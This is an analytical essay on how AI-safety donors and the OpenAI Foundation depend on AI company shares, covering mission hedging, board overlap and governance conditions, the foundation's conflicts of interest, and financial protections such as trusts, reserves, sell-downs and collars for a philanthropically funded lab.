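### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, found only a weak relationship between the performance of AI shares and the pace of AI progress. Between 2008 and 2021, AI models' scores on standard tests had a correlation of 0.17 with chip company shares and 0.15 with the S&P 500, so chip shares were hardly a better hedge than the market as a whole.

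The pattern is similar in other industries. Across 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was about 0.2. After Dickens removed the effect of the overall market, the correlation was close to zero. An industry can grow quickly and still disappoint its shareholders, for example if they expected even faster growth.

He then compared mission hedging with buying a diversified portfolio, partly with borrowed money. If AI progress has a volatility of 15 percent, an AI hedge beats a global portfolio of shares and bonds only if its correlation with progress is at least 0.3. At a volatility of 10 percent, it needs a correlation of 0.5, which he thought was probably about the highest anyone could achieve. The hedge did worse than a portfolio designed to earn higher returns, even under optimistic assumptions.

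*When to diversify?* gives a simple way to estimate what a hedge is worth:

value of the hedge = volatility of the investment × volatility of money's usefulness × correlation between them

Dickens assumes a volatility of 25 percent for an AI hedge. If the usefulness of money varies as much as AI progress, say by 15 percent, and the correlation is 0.3, the hedge is worth 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.3, or about 1.1 percent a year. It was worth 40 percent in the earlier example because share prices and danger moved together perfectly and both changed by large amounts. That example also treats several years as one bet, but this explains only part of the difference. An extra 1.1 percent a year is useful, but it is little reason to keep a whole fortune in one company.

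Dickens thought it 70 percent likely that AI safety donors should not do more mission hedging. But his evidence is old. In 2021, AI was a small part of most large technology companies' business. Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI, so share prices may be more closely correlated with AI progress today, although a few weeks of trading is too little data to tell.

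He also found a better case for mission hedging by investors who can't borrow, including many foundations. Because they can't use borrowed money to increase the returns on a diversified portfolio, he thought they should probably do some mission hedging. If AI companies beat the market by even 1 percentage point a year, their shares could be a better choice than the global portfolio. Investors who expect this may have a good reason to buy AI shares, but that reason is higher returns rather than hedging.

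### A lab can't wait for the boom

The foundation in Roth Tran's model waits to see what happens and then spends everything it has. A grantmaker can do roughly this by giving little in quiet years and a lot in dangerous ones. But a lab has to pay its researchers every month, and it often reserves chips years ahead, before anyone knows whether the boom will last.

If the lab's only donor follows the best plan in the two-state model, the lab will have only half its average budget in a bust. It may then lose the people it most needs in the next boom, when they will be hardest to hire. If the lab needs at least 70 percent of its average budget to keep its core team, the donor can put at most 37.5 percent of its money in lab shares, even if danger and share prices always rise together.

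Mission hedging suits a lab's reserve for expansion better than its basic budget. The reserve could pay for larger safety experiments when competitors train larger models, and the lab would survive if the reserve lost most of its value.

### What a 10 percent fall would cost

The argument so far assumes that a foundation's investments don't affect its judgement. Roth Tran allows for some side effects, such as donors giving less because they disapprove of a foundation's investments. She found that 64 percent of American private foundations accepted no donations in 2011, so this wouldn't affect most of them. But losing donors could affect a lab that depends on donations, especially one that presents itself to donors as an alternative to the companies whose shares it holds.

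The more serious problem is that a foundation that owns part of a lab loses money when someone restrains that lab. If OpenAI lost 10 percent of its value, the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would shrink by about $16.7 billion, nearly 17 times the $1 billion in grants it pledged in 2026.

A pause in frontier training could easily reduce OpenAI's value by more than 10 percent. The foundation would find it much harder to support a pause at OpenAI alone than one that applied to every lab, because OpenAI would fall behind its competitors. However, the foundation only has the power to impose a pause at OpenAI.

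The foundation could easily afford to fund a watchdog group, which might need $2 million a year. But if the group's campaign led to a law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose $1.67 billion. It would also be paying people to criticise a company that most of the foundation's directors help to run.

A non-commercial rival would raise the same problem on a larger scale. A new lab with $1 billion couldn't match OpenAI's models, so the grant would probably do OpenAI little harm. But the more effective the lab became as a counterweight, the more value the foundation's OpenAI shares would lose, particularly if the lab gave away models that OpenAI's customers could use instead.

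However, the foundation can afford such losses. It plans to give away less than 1 percent of its assets in a year, so it could lose $16.7 billion without cancelling any grants. Its directors don't own the money, and the law requires them to serve its charitable mission. A small foundation that needed every dollar would have a stronger financial reason to protect the value of its shares.

The foundation's grants so far are weak evidence about whether it wants to protect OpenAI. It paid for the Berkeley research on AI control, but its 2025 grants were mostly uncontroversial. A foundation with that aim might choose grants like these, but so might a new foundation with few staff. A large grant to a competing lab or a persistent critic would be much stronger evidence of its independence.

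Anthropic's founders and employees face this conflict more personally. If an employee gives half their shares to a lab that campaigns for strict limits on AI companies, the campaign's success could reduce the value of the half they keep.

### Who sits on both OpenAI boards

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Bret Taylor and Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

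OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states could have challenged the restructuring. Both agreed not to object in return for conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

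Under the Delaware conditions, the safety committee belongs to the foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

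OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) adds protections. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. People who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, though the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

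Both states also wanted less overlap between the boards. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded ARC, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He and Kolter are the two foundation directors who are not on the company's board.

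California's wording differs slightly, requiring one "current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the other seven would have to leave the company's board. Either way, most of the people who decide on the foundation's grants would still help run OpenAI.

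The bigger gap is that these conditions mainly cover what the company does. Neither state told the foundation how much to give away, whether to fund OpenAI's critics or rivals, or whether to sell any shares. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests applies to the company's safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, but not to a foundation vote on a grant to a competing lab. The directors' general duty to the mission applies to that vote, but it is much vaguer and harder to enforce.

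Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieve. The 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that the new controls are weaker than the old ones, which, at least in theory, kept profit from influencing OpenAI's decisions.

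Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman. But the episode supports Weissman's broader point, because the board had the legal power to remove Altman and couldn't keep him out. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was set to return.

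### The best defence of the foundation's holding

OpenAI's nonprofit has $167 billion because it kept a claim on a company that became extremely valuable. No donor was likely to give it that much, and if it had sold the claim for cash a few years earlier, it would have far less to spend on health and safety today. On this view, OpenAI's success funds the mission, and a foundation that worked against OpenAI would undermine its own ability to do good.

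The foundation's control over OpenAI may also be worth more than its grants. By delaying a dangerous model at one of the world's leading labs, its safety committee could prevent harm that no outside research group could. Money can't easily buy this kind of power. A foundation that gave it up to fund a small rival might leave OpenAI in the hands of investors who care less about safety.

Christiano's appointment makes this defence more credible. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A foundation that only wanted to protect its shares would probably not have chosen him. But he is one director among many, and he wrote that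 outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

But the foundation doesn't need its 26 percent stake to control OpenAI. Under the California memorandum, it can appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its separate Class N shares, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Selling would leave it with much less to lose from stopping a release, which makes the case for control, if anything, a reason to sell.

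The foundation's stake in OpenAI also goes against one of Roth Tran's main recommendations, which is that foundations keep their holdings small relative to a company's total value so that they don't help companies they oppose. She cites a study in which environmentally minded investors had to account for at least 20 percent of the investment in a polluting company before their choices made it invest in cleaner technology. The foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI. It received the shares in the restructuring rather than buying them, so holding them gives OpenAI no new money, but selling them could make it harder for OpenAI to raise money from other investors.

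Whether a higher cost of capital for OpenAI would be good depends on what one thinks of the company. Someone who believes it is more careful than its competitors would want it to have plenty of capital, but someone who thinks every frontier lab is moving too fast might count the higher cost as a benefit of selling the shares.

### Spending now or later

People who worry about AI disagree about how quickly the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money. Those who want it to move faster argue that waiting is a mistake whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company grows steadily, the foundation will get richer much faster than it gives money away. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the foundation will be vastly richer, but the most important decisions may already have been made. If OpenAI's shares crash, the foundation will lose much of its money.

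The foundation could give away much more without losing much of its future wealth, even if its shares grow enormously. That possible growth is the main argument for waiting, since most charities would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. If the foundation's assets doubled every year, $167 billion would become about $10.7 trillion in six years. Giving away $20 billion at the end of each year would reduce that by about 12 percent, and would provide the money while AI safety research is still small.

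A more practical objection is that a new foundation can't spend billions well straight away. Coefficient Giving, which has far more experience, didn't direct more than $1 billion in a single year until 2025. If the OpenAI Foundation tried to give away $20 billion next year, it would probably waste a lot of it. This justifies increasing its giving over a few years, perhaps to 5 percent of its assets by 2028, but not staying at $1 billion a year.

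The foundation can also decide separately when to sell and when to spend. It could sell shares when it has the opportunity, keep the proceeds in safer investments, and make grants as it finds good projects. It would give up some gains if the boom continued, but a crash could no longer take away money already set aside for grants.

The OpenAI Foundation may not have long to decide. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI could be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take several months to several years. TuttoTech quotes his warning that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than almost the whole previous decade. The lab in the earlier example also had to wait 18 months for cash from promised shares. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would give away $1.5 billion in 18 months, or about 0.9 percent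 of its assets.

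## Ways to reduce the dependence, and what each costs

A donor who wants a lab to be independent could give it several years of funding upfront and keep no say over the money. Most other protections are substitutes for when donors can't or won't do this. This section compares the costs for a hypothetical lab that spends $2 billion a year, about a sixth of what Anthropic spends on training, research and internal use.

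### Paying in advance

The donor can put three years of funding into an irrevocable trust, run by trustees whom neither the donor nor the lab can dismiss. At $2 billion a year, that takes $6 billion, or about $5.8 billion if the trustees pay the lab at the start of each year and earn 4 percent a year on the rest.

If a donor puts three years of funding into a trust, they can't threaten to withdraw for a while. But if the lab needs 18 months to replace a dominant donor, the donor starts to regain bargaining power halfway through the three years, when the lab needs to know who will pay for the fourth. Topping up the trust every year avoids this, because the lab then always has at least two years of money left.

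The trustees should hold cash or short-term government debt. If they kept the $6 billion in lab shares and the price fell 60 percent, the remaining $2.4 billion would last a little over 14 months.

A trust gives much less protection against clawback. If the donor was insolvent or fraudulent, the bankruptcy estate can pursue the trust just as it could the lab. Before accepting the money, the trustees can ask for audited accounts and a list of the donor's debts. These might reveal heavy borrowing against shares but probably wouldn't uncover a fraud like FTX's. Paying the whole gift up front helps a little, because the periods in which an estate can reclaim a gift run from the date of each payment, so a lump sum becomes safe sooner than a series of instalments.

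Advance payment is expensive if the lab is growing. If its costs triple every year, three years of funding cost $26 billion ($2 billion, $6 billion and $18 billion). The donor may also give up large gains by selling shares early. Anthropic shares sold for $6 billion at the April 2026 price would have been worth about $28 billion on 3 December.

The donor also loses the power to stop funding a lab that has become dangerous, so the trust needs the same kind of emergency clause as a binding pledge.

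### Notice periods

A donor who won't pay in advance can sign a binding agreement to keep paying for a fixed time after giving notice. If the donor supplies 70 percent of the lab's budget, or $1.4 billion a year, an 18-month notice period commits the donor to another $2.1 billion. The lab gives up very little in return, though some donors will promise less if they can't leave quickly.

A funding agreement that a court would enforce helps if a donor changes their mind, but not much if the donor is ruined, because the lab then has a claim on someone who can't pay.

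The donor could set aside shares as security. The shares would have to be worth $5.25 billion at the start to cover $2.1 billion after a 60 percent fall. A donor willing to tie up that much could probably sell some of the shares and pay the $2.1 billion into a trust instead.

### Limits on each donor's share

Capping the share of income that any one donor may supply protects the lab's independence, but it can cost the lab most of its budget. Suppose the lab sets the cap at 20 percent. One donor offers $1.4 billion a year and six others offer $100 million each. The lab can accept only $150 million from the largest donor, which leaves it with $750 million a year instead of $2 billion.

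The lab could keep its full budget by finding at least five donors who each give up to $400 million a year. That would be a large commitment even for Coefficient Giving. Alternatively, the lab could take the largest donor's extra money as an advance payment into the trust, where the donor can't use it as leverage.

Limiting how much the lab takes from each donor does not protect it from a fall in wealth that hits all of them at once. By the correlation formula given earlier, ten donors with AI fortunes are almost as risky as one. The lab could reduce this risk by also limiting the share of its income that comes from AI wealth as a whole. If that share were 40 percent and those donors cut their giving by 60 percent, the lab would lose 24 percent of its income.

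But under that limit, a lab that spends $2 billion a year has to raise $1.2 billion outside AI. The donors most interested in funding a frontier lab often made their money in AI, so the limit may be the hardest protection to adopt. Governments could supply some of the money, as Canada and Germany plan to do for LawZero, but a government can also become a dominant donor.

### Reserves

A lab that receives and spends $2 billion a year would need $3 billion for an 18-month reserve. Building the reserve over three years would leave only $1 billion a year for research during that time. For a lab trying to stay at the frontier, the delay to its research may be worse than the risk the reserve removes.

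The reserve also runs out sooner if the lab's costs grow. If they triple every year, $3 billion lasts less than 11 months, and covering 18 months takes about $7.6 billion.

Reserves help with all three failures because a lab can use them to cover its expenses whatever caused the loss. They are least reliable in a clawback, when the donor's bankruptcy estate may claim the reserve itself. A lab can reduce that risk by building its reserve from many donors' gifts, so that no single bankruptcy threatens all of it.

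### Separating money from control

The cheapest protection is a rule that no gift comes with a board seat for the donor or the donor's relatives or employees. It costs little more than lawyers' fees, unless the lab loses gifts from donors who insist on a seat. Musk's conditions for resuming his gifts to OpenAI would have broken such a rule.

A donor-funded lab could use a trust like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep both donors and managers from picking the board. Anthropic's trust is meant to have five independent trustees. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits, so they don't lose money if the board slows the company down.

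Anthropic's arrangement has limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard for stockholders that depends on a supermajority, and the required size grows over time. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL) reports that because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

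Directors with a conflict can also recuse themselves, which means leaving the discussion and not voting. This works well when one or two directors have a conflict, but most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. If everyone who also sits on the company's board had to stay out of votes on grants to OpenAI's competitors or critics, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could vote. The foundation would need several more independent directors, or an outside committee with its own grant budget, before recusal could work there.

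Neither rule prevents self-censorship by managers who depend on one donor for next year's salaries.

### Selling a large holding gradually

A foundation that owns $100 billion of lab shares could reduce its exposure by selling a fixed percentage of its remaining shares each year, which investors call a sell-down. If it sells 10 percent a year at a steady price, it sells $10 billion in the first year and $9 billion in the second, and has $81 billion left in shares.

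If the price then falls 60 percent, the shares are worth $32.4 billion. With the $19 billion in cash, the foundation has $51.4 billion, compared with $40 billion if it had sold nothing. If the price doubles instead, it has $181 billion rather than $200 billion. The table shows the results for faster sales, ignoring tax, grants and interest on the cash.

| Sold each year | Cash after two years | Total if the price then falls 60% | Total if it doubles |
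| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| 10% | $19 billion | $51.4 billion | $181 billion |
| 25% | $43.8 billion | $66.3 billion | $156.3 billion |
| 50% | $75 billion | $85 billion | $125 billion |

If the foundation sells 10 percent of its remaining shares each year, it still loses almost half its wealth in the crash. Selling half its shares takes six to seven years, which is slow for an asset that can lose half its value in six weeks, as Nvidia's shares did. But the $19 billion it has already raised would fund the lab for more than nine years at $2 billion a year. A foundation this rich can therefore secure one lab's funding long before it protects its own wealth, as long as it sets the cash aside for the lab.

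It should also publish the selling schedule and follow it automatically, because holders can usually find a reason to delay selling. A fixed schedule makes it easier for people with inside information to sell legally, but they can't then wait for a better time.

Lock-ups delay any plan to sell newly listed shares, and they usually prohibit hedging too. Holders can avoid some of the delay by selling shares in the listing itself. Otherwise, a lab that expects money from those shares carries the full risk of a price fall until the lock-up ends.

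Market depth, or how much buyers will buy without a large fall in price, is a bigger obstacle for OpenAI's shares, which had no public market when employees sold theirs. Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) describes three employee sales, worth $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026. Each was roughly 1 percent of the company's value at the time. If the OpenAI Foundation sold 10 percent of a 26 percent stake in a year, it would sell 2.6 percent of the company.

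Outside investors such as SoftBank bought the shares in the first two sales, but OpenAI used its own money in the third. If it also used its own money to buy shares from the foundation, the foundation's finances would be safer, but OpenAI would have less money for computing.

Tax is a smaller problem if the donor gives the shares away before anyone sells them. A Californian founder in the highest tax brackets who sold shares that had cost almost nothing would owe more than a third of the proceeds in tax. A public charity that received the same shares could sell them without tax, and a private foundation would pay 1.39 percent of the gain. Donors therefore have a tax reason to make the irrevocable gift before selling, which also suits the lab.

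### Insurance against a fall

A foundation that doesn't want to sell can buy put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a set price until a set date. If the shares trade at $100 and it buys one-year puts at $70, its loss that year is limited to 30 percent plus the cost of the options.

That cost is high for volatile shares. With an annual volatility of 60 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent, the Black–Scholes formula gives a cost of about 7.3 percent of the shares' value. Protecting a $100 billion stake for one year would cost about $7.3 billion, more than the lab spends in three years.

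The foundation could pay for the puts by selling the right to buy its shares at a higher price, an arrangement called a collar. On the same assumptions, it could cover the whole cost by giving up any rise above about $182. The foundation would keep much of the possible gain, but only for a year, and the next collar would start from the price at that time.

Collars work better for a small part of a large stake than for all of it. A bank that sells puts usually protects itself by selling borrowed shares, so insuring $100 billion of stock could push down the price much as a sale would. The bank might also fail in the crash the foundation is worried about. But a donor waiting a few months to sell $1 billion of listed shares for a lab could reasonably use a collar, unless a lock-up forbids it.

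### What older foundations did with their founders' companies

The Ford Foundation once owned about 88 percent of Ford Motor Company's shares. In January 1956 it sold 10.2 million shares, a little over a fifth of its holding, in the company's initial public offering. At $64.50 each, they raised about $658 million. The foundation sold the rest by 1974.

The Ford Foundation gave up no control when it sold its Ford shares, because they carried no votes while it owned them and the family held the voting shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a similar arrangement. The sales ended the foundation's dependence on one company but left it exposed to the wider market, and it roughly halved its giving after the crash of 1973–74.

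The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave up much more. It owned all of the drug company Wellcome until 1986, when a stock market listing reduced its stake to about three quarters. In 1992 it sold shares for about £2.3 billion, which left it with about 40 percent of the company. It had hoped to sell more, but demand was weak.

In 1995 the Wellcome Trust accepted a takeover offer from the rival drug company Glaxo, although Wellcome's managers wanted to remain independent. The deal valued the company at about £9 billion. The trust became one of the world's largest funders of medical research, with investments worth more than £35 billion by 2024, but Glaxo absorbed Wellcome. A charity might not consider a similar sale a success if it gave a less careful lab control of a safety-minded one.

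The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has kept control of Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, through a holding company with about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes. The share price fell by about two thirds between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, reducing the value of the stake from roughly $185 billion to $65 billion. At its peak, the stake was worth somewhat more than the OpenAI Foundation's entire assets at the end of 2025.

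The fall did not force the foundation to cut its grants at once, because Novo Nordisk kept paying dividends and the foundation had a large portfolio of other investments. Its share of the dividends was about 14 billion Danish kroner a year, more than the roughly 10 billion kroner in grants it awarded in 2024. In November 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of the company's independent directors, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair.

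Novo Nordisk's foundation is the best precedent for keeping a concentrated holding, but OpenAI's foundation can't easily copy it. A profitable drug company's dividends can fund grants during a slump. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so its foundation has to sell shares, borrow or rely on cash it has already raised.

### The US limit on business holdings

American law forces some private foundations to sell company shares. Since 1969, it has limited a foundation to 20 percent of a company's voting shares, minus whatever percentage insiders hold, such as its main donors and their close relatives. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people control the company. A foundation can always hold up to 2 percent, whatever its insiders own.

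A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authorities can allow five more for an unusually large or complicated gift. If it doesn't sell in time, it owes a tax of 10 percent of the excess shares' value, and eventually 200 percent. Congress extended the rule to donor-advised funds in 2006. Ordinary public charities are exempt, and in practice so are foreign foundations like Novo Nordisk's.

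If the OpenAI Foundation lost its public charity status, selling ordinary shares might not be enough to comply with the rule, which measures votes mainly by the power to elect directors. The foundation's Class N shares give it all of that power. The foundation would have to give up that control unless the tax authorities accepted that controlling OpenAI is charitable work.

Anthropic's founders are less constrained by the limit. Each owns about 243 million shares, so 80 percent of one founder's holding is just over 1 percent of the company, which is within the 2 percent allowance. A joint foundation for all seven would hold about 8 percent, and it isn't clear how the limit would treat the founders' special voting share, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Separate foundations would be simpler, but a lab would then have seven boards to approach.

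### Steady money or votes

When a foundation sells shares in an ordinary company with one vote per share, its money becomes steadier, but it loses majority control before it has sold most of its stake. Suppose a foundation owns 60 percent of a company and sells 10 percent of its remaining shares each year. After two years it owns 48.6 percent and has lost its majority, but 81 percent of its original holding is still exposed to a crash.

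Whether this matters depends on what the foundation wants the votes for. If it only wants to fund an independent lab, it has little use for votes in another company. But if the votes let it stop a dangerous model, it may reasonably accept weaker finances to keep them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely avoided the choice between selling shares and keeping control by putting control in special shares. If the OpenAI Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, investors might pay less for the company because its controlling owner would have no financial stake in its success. But OpenAI has already raised huge sums on terms that give the foundation control.

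This depends on the foundation keeping its special Class N shares. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers would continue after a stock market listing. Until that is clear, the foundation has reason to be careful about how it sells, but not to avoid selling.

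### What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted so far

The protections OpenAI has adopted mostly concern control of the company. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the foundation's safety committee had formally asked to delay two models. The company must also give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about what it needs.

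Other protections are weaker or unpublished. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns for stronger oversight, found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The coalition tends to interpret gaps in public information unfavourably, but it also lists many conditions that OpenAI appears to have met.

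The OpenAI Foundation has announced no schedule for selling its shares and no cash reserve for future grants. Its grant promises are in dollars, which protects recipients from a modest fall in the share price. It could keep its promise of $1 billion in grants even if its shares lost 90 percent of their value, provided it could find a buyer.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund currently offers a lab little protection, because the company owns it and has not yet published its full governance rules.

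Shares that Anthropic's employees have already given to donor-advised funds are safer, and the funds can diversify once they are free to sell. The founders have adopted the fewest protections, because they can revoke their pledges and have published no plan to turn their shares into cash.

Anthropic has made at least one smaller commitment in cash. According to Canelakes, it pledged $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, using a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. A philanthropically funded frontier lab would want a similar commitment more than a hundred times as large.

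### A combination that covers all three failures

The lab's best protection is probably an independent trust with enough cash to cover the lab's costs for three years. Five unrelated donors would contribute equally, and none would get a board seat. Donors who own AI shares would sell them before giving. The trustees would add a reserve large enough to repay one donor's entire gift if that donor went bankrupt.

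For a lab that spends $2 billion a year, the five donors pay $1.5 billion each, or $7.5 billion in total. If an estate reclaims one of the gifts, the trust still has the full $6 billion, enough for three years of spending. If a single donor had given all the money, the estate could reclaim the whole reserve, however large. This risk is a stronger reason to limit each donor's share than the risk of losing one donor's next payment.

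| Lab's yearly costs | First three years | Reserve for one clawback | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 billion, constant | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $2 billion, tripling each year | $26 billion | $6.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| $12 billion, constant | $36 billion | $9 billion | $45 billion |

The trust's running costs, including trustees, lawyers and outside evaluators, would be small by comparison. If two donors went bankrupt together and their estates reclaimed everything, the lab spending $2 billion a year would have $4.5 billion left, enough for 27 months. If a crash stopped only the donors' future giving, the lab would have at least two years to find other money or shrink in an orderly way, as long as the donors had topped up the trust every year and the lab had signed no computing contracts that ran longer than its money.

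At a constant $2 billion a year, this seems affordable. The OpenAI Foundation could pay a fifth of the $7.5 billion with less than 1 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. It would be harder to find four other donors of that size whose money came from somewhere else.

If the lab's costs tripled every year, the fourth year would cost $54 billion, and donors would have to add that amount after the first year to keep three years of funding in the trust. No plausible group of donors could keep doing this. A philanthropically funded lab can protect itself well this way if it accepts a fixed budget, but it would then probably fall behind the frontier.
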